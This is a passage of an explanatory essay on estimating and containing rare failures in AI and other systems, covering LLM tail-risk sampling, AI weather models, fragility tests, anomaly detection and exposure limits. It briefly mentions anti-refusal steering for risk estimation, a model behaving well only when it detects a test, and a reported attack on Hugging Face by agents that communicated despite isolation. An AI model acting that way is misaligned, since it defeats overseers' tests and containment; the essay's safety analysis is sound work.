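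Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full responses from larger models. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

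One method reduces the number of responses needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. It uses an unsafe version of each model, made by shifting the model's internal activity away from refusal, and then corrects for the difference between the two versions. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

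Their estimates also changed greatly with wording. Rephrasing one request, without any trickery, raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the others. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst case among a large set of rephrasings from a random 30% of them.

People who can't see inside a model have fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only a model's responses to estimate how often ordinary prompts would make the model consume extreme amounts of resources. The paper applies the method to 12 models, including two frontier models. Many searches for failures, by contrast, find severe cases without estimating how often they would occur.

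### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods need a definition of failure. A company that measures how often its model begins a reply with an offensive word does not learn how often the model would leak a customer's data. The methods also need a description of the inputs, such as a sample of real prompts or a rule for generating them, and the estimate is valid only while that description remains accurate.

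These methods don't require anyone to foresee the cause of a failure. If testers define a failure, such as a leak, well enough to recognise it, importance sampling can find a way for it to happen that none of them had imagined. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives some small probability to anything a model could encounter after release. Researchers could then estimate the chance that the model would do something catastrophic, even if it behaves well whenever it detects a test. They would still need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident, and no existing method comes close to working at that scale.

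### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting offers a clear test of whether a model that has learned from moderate events can handle extreme ones, because researchers can delete known storms from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a model that learns to forecast from a reconstruction of past weather. One version was trained on all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another was trained without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the top three on the five-point scale of wind strength. Other versions were trained without those storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

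The researchers then tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather in general, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure.

The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there. They had apparently learned from strong storms elsewhere, even though their inputs differ from region to region. In later work on the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues called this "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation. An event can be unprecedented in one place but similar to events elsewhere in a model's training data. This is encouraging for local grey swans, but not for a storm stronger than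 any in the training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) also concluded that physics-based models outperform AI forecasts of record-breaking extremes. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model that predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models, did worse than them on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. AI models therefore seem to have difficulty with other rare patterns as well as extremes in strength.

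Newer models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational versions improved on conventional forecasts in several respects, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good evidence that AI models can forecast dangerous storms. It doesn't overturn the earlier experiment, because nobody removed the strongest storms from these models' training data. Even after further training on another source, the operational models produced a range of storm intensities close to that in their original training data.

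Developers could also try to generate storms that are missing from the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes in starting conditions that would have turned Hurricane Fiona towards the US coast in 2022, when it actually moved north over the Atlantic. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower, which means a more intense storm. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes and suggest using them for training data and emergency planning. The method lets people study such grey swans, provided that the weather model is accurate under conditions that are new to it.

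### Can anyone compute a small probability?

Taleb argues in *The Fourth Quadrant* that statistics cannot guide some decisions. He sorts decisions by whether the randomness has thin or fat tails, and by whether the outcome depends only on whether something is true or also on how large the event is. His fourth quadrant combines fat tails with outcomes that depend on size. Taleb (2008) gives a technical version of the argument in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* and concludes that nobody can compute the role of tail events in that quadrant.

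Stated odds of very rare events come from a model rather than from evidence, as Taleb argues in *The Hard Problem*. A sample can't confirm the model, because it contains little or no data from the part of the tail that matters. The problem is worse when the size of losses matters as well as their probability. In the earlier example, if the true ξ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, losses above 1,000 are about four times as likely, but they contribute about 20 times as much to the average loss. At ξ = 1, their contribution becomes infinite.

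In *The limits of statistics*, the statistician William Briggs says his own thesis, that people are too sure of themselves, is nearly the same as Taleb's.

But a wide interval with stated assumptions can still be useful. Suppose a firm has 100 losses a year and wants to know the chance that at least one will exceed 1,000. The interval from 1 in 38 million to 1 in 7,700 for each loss gives a yearly chance between about 1 in 380,000 and 1.3%. If the firm would buy extra insurance only when the chance exceeded 5%, it can decide not to buy. If its threshold were 0.1%, it couldn't decide from this interval and would need more data or a contract that caps its losses.

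The interval covers only the error from a limited sample, not the error from a wrong formula or a changing world. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with other thresholds and formulas and report the whole range of results. If the results differ too much to guide any decision, Taleb's objection holds for that case.

The objection applies more to how much harm each failure does than to how often a language model fails. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts of failure against tens of thousands of further queries, but their method doesn't estimate harm.

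The case for extrapolating failure rates is also weaker at large scales. Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But 90,000 queries is about two orders of magnitude more than 1,000, while a billion is six. Nobody has tested the extrapolation over that range, and Schwarzer and Niekum found its forecasts too low over much shorter ones. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecasts during deployment, so that a developer could notice them becoming inaccurate while the extrapolation was still short.

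## What can be done about surprises that no test contains?

People can limit the harm from an event without foreseeing it or estimating its probability. The most dependable way is to restrict how much damage a system can do, because a restriction can work whatever causes the failure. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, measuring how fast harm grows and learning from small failures can also help, but each misses some kinds of surprise.

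### Anomaly detection and false alarms

An anomaly detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks, such as its distance from the nearest training example. When the score passes a threshold, the system asks a person to take over or switches to a cautious fallback, as when a driving program pulls over. Engineers have no examples of future surprises, so they have to set the threshold using data they already have, for instance at a level that 1% of ordinary inputs exceed.

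Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce far too many false alarms when real anomalies are rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are truly anomalous. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of ordinary payments raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the bank needs about 42 people working eight-hour days. If a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the share of anomalies caught to 60%, four or five people can check the alarms, but the detector misses 40 anomalies a day instead of 10.

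An automatic fallback is cheaper than a reviewer, but it has to be safe during the anomaly that triggers it. Delaying a suspicious payment by an hour rarely does much harm, but a car that stops whenever it detects something unfamiliar may stop on a railway crossing.

Engineers also have to choose what to monitor. At Knight Capital, the inputs were routine but the flood of outgoing orders was highly unusual, so probably only a detector on the output would have raised an alarm. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and his co-author suggest using detectors to block unprecedented actions by AI agents. This could catch failures that begin with an ordinary input, though it would also block some useful new actions.

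Recent results for language models are mixed. In the 2026 study by Stacey and colleagues, one of the best probes lost about half its score when it was trained on questions from a different kind of task than the one used to test it. These probes assess answers rather than detect unfamiliar inputs, but the drop is worrying because a safety monitor matters most when the data are unfamiliar.

An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. Hendrycks and his co-author list the objection that detecting a rogue AI system is useless if it is already almost unstoppable, and they want detectors to give substantial lead time. If the damage from a spreading failure starts at $1,000 and doubles every hour, it reaches $32,000 after five hours and about $33 million after fifteen. Long delays do happen. For example, OpenAI traced the 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only a week after the attack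 had ended.

They also consider the objection that more intelligent models will detect anomalies easily, making special research unnecessary. They reply that it is hard to argue that even a superintelligence could detect every black swan as soon as it started to emerge. This is a good reason to work on earlier detection, but it also implies that some surprises will get past any detector.

### Measuring how fast harm grows

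Taleb and four economists at the International Monetary Fund proposed a test of fragility that doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of a shock. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, start with a shock of size x, make it smaller and larger by the same amount d, and compare the outcomes:

H = [f(x − d) + f(x + d)] / 2 − f(x)

Here f is the outcome of a shock of a given size. If f measures losses, a positive H means harm grows faster than the shock, so the system is fragile. If f measures profit or capital, a negative H means the same.

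Suppose two companies rely on AI systems to take orders, and the systems go down for one, two or three hours.

| Length of outage | Loss at company A | Loss at company B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 hours | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 hours | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| H, with x = 2 and d = 1 | 0 | $30,000 |

A stress test with only a two-hour outage would make the companies look equally safe. But if half of all outages last one hour and half last three, company A loses $20,000 per outage on average and company B loses $50,000, whether the cause is a power cut, a cyberattack or something nobody has imagined. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), a companion paper by Taleb and Douady, uses a ratio instead of a difference, which here is 1 for A and 2.5 for B.

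Taleb and colleagues illustrate this kind of fragility with the French bank Société Générale. In January 2008 the bank discovered a trader's unauthorised positions and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. The sale was so large that it pushed prices down, and the bank lost far more on this one surprise than it would have lost on ten separate sales of $7 billion.

They also tested 12 large American banks against five years of almost no economic growth, and against slightly better and worse versions of that scenario. One bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was 1.639% in the main scenario, 2.835% in the better one and 0.373% in the worse one. H is therefore (2.835 + 0.373)/2 − 1.639, or about −0.035 percentage points, which indicates slight fragility. Another bank ranked ninth of the 12 by loss of capital but fourth by fragility, so an ordinary stress test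 would have made it look safer than it was.

A low H doesn't mean losses are small. The bank with the second-largest loss of capital ranked only eighth or tenth for fragility, depending on the scenario. In the extreme case, a system destroyed by even a tiny shock has an H of zero, because a bigger shock can't make things any worse.

Taleb and colleagues argue that the test can work even if the model behind it is inaccurate, much as a faulty tape measure can still show whether a child is growing. This holds only under certain conditions. For example, the model's error must not change from an overestimate to an underestimate. The test can also miss a sudden jump in losses. If company A's backup power runs out and a four-hour outage costs it $500,000, the original test still gives zero, while a test with outages of zero, two and four hours gives $230,000. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that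 there is no obvious point to stop trying other shocks. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) adds that a system built to withstand stress up to a fixed level is particularly fragile to errors about how much stress to expect.

The main objection to this kind of test is that somebody still has to choose what to vary, which requires foreseeing how a surprise could do damage, even without foreseeing its cause. A test that varies the length of an outage covers outages from any cause, but it misses a system that keeps running and sends customers the wrong goods.

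No published study appears to have applied this test directly to the harm from a machine learning system. de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, come close. They tested five systems built on language models, four of which combined several agents. Each system received 50 banking-risk questions and 500 harder versions with contradictions, excess detail, ambiguity or outdated information. An automated judge's quality scores were 32–35% lower for the harder versions.

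They then used the judge's scores to estimate the effective stress on each system, and found that these estimates varied more than the stress they had applied. They call this pattern "antifragility-compatible" because a future system might learn from the variation, but they emphasize that it doesn't mean immediate improvement. The pattern is weak evidence even of the potential to improve, since random differences between answers could also increase the variation.

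de la Chica and colleagues also fitted curves that show whether quality falls faster as stress increases, so their data would allow something closer to Taleb's test. But quality is a poor substitute for harm. A score that can't fall below zero has to level off eventually, which could make a system look less fragile just as its mistakes become most expensive.

### Learning from failures

Taleb calls a system antifragile if it gains from shocks. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identified no AI model of the time that met this standard. In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) applied the term to a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. They removed some of the parameters and also attacked the network's inputs, and they called a parameter antifragile if removing it improved performance. Retraining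 only the robust and antifragile parameters made some image models more accurate under attack. This is a useful way to find harmful parameters, but improving a network by removing them is different from the network learning from a shock.

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, gives a definition for systems that make a series of decisions in a changing environment. It is based on regret, the difference between the total cost of the system's decisions and the total cost of the best decision at each moment:

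regret = h(V)

V measures how much the environment changes. The system is antifragile if h is strictly concave, which means each extra unit of change adds less regret than the one before. For example, if h is the square root, quadrupling V from 100 to 400 only doubles regret from 10 to 20.

This property is weaker than the one Taleb describes. A strictly concave function that never goes below zero must keep rising if V has no upper limit, so more change always means more regret. Each additional unit of change adds less regret than the last, but change doesn't bring the system closer to the best possible decisions.

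Even this may be impossible in the worst case. Theorists have shown that when unpredictable changes keep coming, no method can avoid regret that grows in proportion to the changes. Jin replies that real environments have regularities, such as hidden conditions that a system could learn to recognise before they change. But he warns that assuming smoothness or predictability may rule out surprises. This is a serious problem for his approach, because a black swan may break the regularity that the system relies on.

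Jin suggests several research directions that could lead to antifragility. Systems could forecast shifts, practise on many tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones, and keep a range of behaviours, so that a damaged robot, for instance, could switch to another way of walking. Developers could also expose systems to many kinds of attack in training, as a form of vaccination. Jin acknowledges that practical algorithms and guarantees have yet to be developed.

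*Position*, which Jin wrote with Hyunin Lee, moves the focus from a single system to the people who build and test it. Its formal definition says that a black swan occurs when this gap is large:

robustness gap = V(π*) − V(π†)

V is now the real value of a policy, π* is the policy that would work best in the real world, and π† is the one that looks best to the people who chose it. Suppose a delivery company expects a route plan to earn $95,000, but a flood cuts that to $40,000, while the best plan would have earned $100,000. The robustness gap is $60,000, the difference between what the best plan would have earned and what the chosen plan earned. Jin and Lee treat the $55,000 difference between the company's expected and actual earnings as a separate quantity.

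The formal definition excludes disasters that no better decision could have avoided, even if they took everyone by surprise. If the flood had kept every plan from earning more than $40,000, the company would have been just as wrong about its own plan, but the robustness gap would have been zero.

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap falls over successive updates, and fragile if the average rises. The average can keep falling even after a recent setback. If the gaps after four updates are 100, 10, 10 and 30, the running average falls from 100 to 55, 40 and 37.5, even though the latest gap is three times the previous one. The definition also doesn't require shocks to cause the improvement, so a system that improved through ordinary maintenance in a calm year could qualify. The gap is also hard to measure because nobody knows the best real policy, so Jin and Lee suggest comparing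 a system with the best available model of the world instead.

Their practical advice is more useful than the definition. They recommend that developers:

- keep testing after release and invite outside testers;
- add newly discovered attacks to benchmarks;
- use isolated test environments to explore situations that they consider impossible;
- report vulnerabilities to a shared register, like the one that cybersecurity researchers use.

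They treat a claim to have passed "the" robustness test as a warning sign. They acknowledge that continual testing takes a lot of computing power and skill, and that publishing vulnerabilities can help attackers.

The main objection is that people can only learn from failures they survive. If it takes three failures to understand a hazard, and each has a 10% chance of being fatal, there is a 27% chance that at least one will be fatal. Both papers reply that developers should seek recoverable failures in simulations and small trials. This works when small and large failures share causes. But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it, and a small trial may never produce the conditions that make a failure large.

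### Limits on what a system can do

Restricting a system's authority caps the loss from causes nobody has thought of. If an AI agent can spend at most $500 per purchase, a bad purchase can cost no more than that, whether it results from a misread invoice, a software fault or fraud. But 1,000 bad purchases could cost $500,000, so the agent also needs a limit on its total spending.

Knight Capital's losses averaged about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic halt after a loss of $20 million would have stopped the firm's trading in about two minutes, even if no one knew about the old code on the server. In the Flash Crash, the futures price began to recover after a pause of only five seconds. But automatic halts also interrupt legitimate activity. A trading firm might reach its loss limit on a volatile day and have to halt just when its customers most want to sell.

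Staged deployment limits how many people a new system can affect before its developers learn how it behaves. Suppose a flaw does $1,000 of damage in one use out of 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, it does $1 million of damage a day. If the developers first release the system for 1% of those uses, the flaw costs $10,000 a day and still shows up about ten times daily. But a week-long release at that scale has less than a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses. A small release can also miss failures that need many users at once, such as thousands of trading agents selling the same shares.

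Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures independently, all three miss the same failure only once in 1,000. If they share a weakness that defeats all of them in 5% of cases, they together miss at least 5% of failures, which is at least 50 times as many. Three monitors built on the same language model may add little protection beyond what one provides, whereas a monitor, a spending limit and a human check are less likely to fail together.

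Operators can stop a system only if they notice the problem and the stop works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged thousands of messages when they were supposed to be isolated, so developers can't assume that a restriction will hold against a capable system. Stopping can also be dangerous. An operator can switch off a shopping agent at any time, but must have a safe replacement ready before switching off the software flying an aircraft.

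### Rules for harms that regulators can't specify

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, asks how regulators can prepare for very large harms from AI when they don't know what form the harms will take. He cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee its effects on society, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is expensive and difficult to change.

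Kolt proposes five principles for regulators: anticipate large harms, use varied measures, choose measures that still work as AI spreads, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes. He argues that the measures should be as uncorrelated as possible, so that the failure of one doesn't cause the others to fail. Regulators could require chip makers and cloud companies to vet their customers, and require developers to limit how people can use, modify or copy their models. They could also protect employees who report dangers and let private auditors compete for work under government supervision.

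He warns that rules about AI focused too much on finished products and neglected research and development. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because it took place during an evaluation. He also doubts that human oversight can keep up with fast, widely used systems, and wants governments to invest in automated auditing. Automated auditing could work at a larger scale, but auditors built on similar models might miss the same failures.

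One of his experiments would test the regulators' methods. Regulators could pay people to find flaws in high-risk systems, randomly assign different rewards to see which work best, and secretly plant a few flaws to see whether anyone finds them. Planted flaws would only show how well the scheme finds flaws that regulators can imagine, which is also the weakness of a test with held-out attacks. But the people paid to search could also find flaws that no regulator had thought of.

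Kolt's advice on worst outcomes draws on the maximin rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose one policy gains $100 million in a good year and loses $50 million in a bad one, while a stricter policy gains $20 million or loses $10 million. Under maximin, the stricter policy is the better choice even if only one year in 100 is bad, although the looser policy would then gain an average of $98.5 million a year and the stricter one $19.7 million. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, considers maximin unsuitable for most public policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities.

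The rule doesn't fully solve the problem of black swans, because comparing worst cases requires some idea of what they are. Kolt also recognises that restrictions can do harm by delaying useful technology, including tools that would make AI safer. He concludes that neither acting nor waiting is safe by default.

Risks that nobody can describe are hard to cover by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it defines these as "foreseeable and material" risks, so the requirement covers grey swans but not black swans. The act also protects employees who report dangers, as Kolt recommends. This protection could help if an employee notices a problem that the published assessment missed.

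### Compared with more robustness training

Robustness training has an important advantage over these approaches: when it succeeds, the system keeps doing its job. The best approach depends partly on whether the hazard is familiar and whether anything about it looks unusual.

| Approach | Rare event of a known kind | Unforeseen event that looks unusual | Unforeseen event that looks routine | Main cost |
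|---|---|---|---|---|
| More robustness training | Often helps | Helps if it resembles the training | Little help | Data, computing power and sometimes ordinary accuracy |
| Anomaly detection | Can hand over in time | Often helps | Helps only if the effects look unusual | False alarms and reviewers |
| Fragility testing | Shows how fast harm grows | Same, if the chosen variable covers it | Same, if the chosen variable covers it | Trials at several shock sizes, then repairs |
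| Learning from failures | Helps after the first cases | Helps if the first case is survivable | Helps once someone finds the cause | Continual testing and some real failures |
| Limits on exposure | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss, if the limit holds | Less useful systems, even on ordinary days |

Limits on exposure protect against the most hazards, but they have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. Deciding whether a limit is worthwhile therefore requires a rough estimate of how likely unforeseen failures are overall, and careful analysts could disagree about that estimate.

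Limits and detectors are also less helpful during an emergency, when people need the system most. A weather model that gives no forecast for a record storm avoids a wrong forecast but leaves a city without a warning. The best fallback is another forecaster with different weaknesses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, physics-based models still outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes. A weather service that kept paying for both could use the AI model on ordinary days and give more weight to the physics-based one when conditions move outside the training data.
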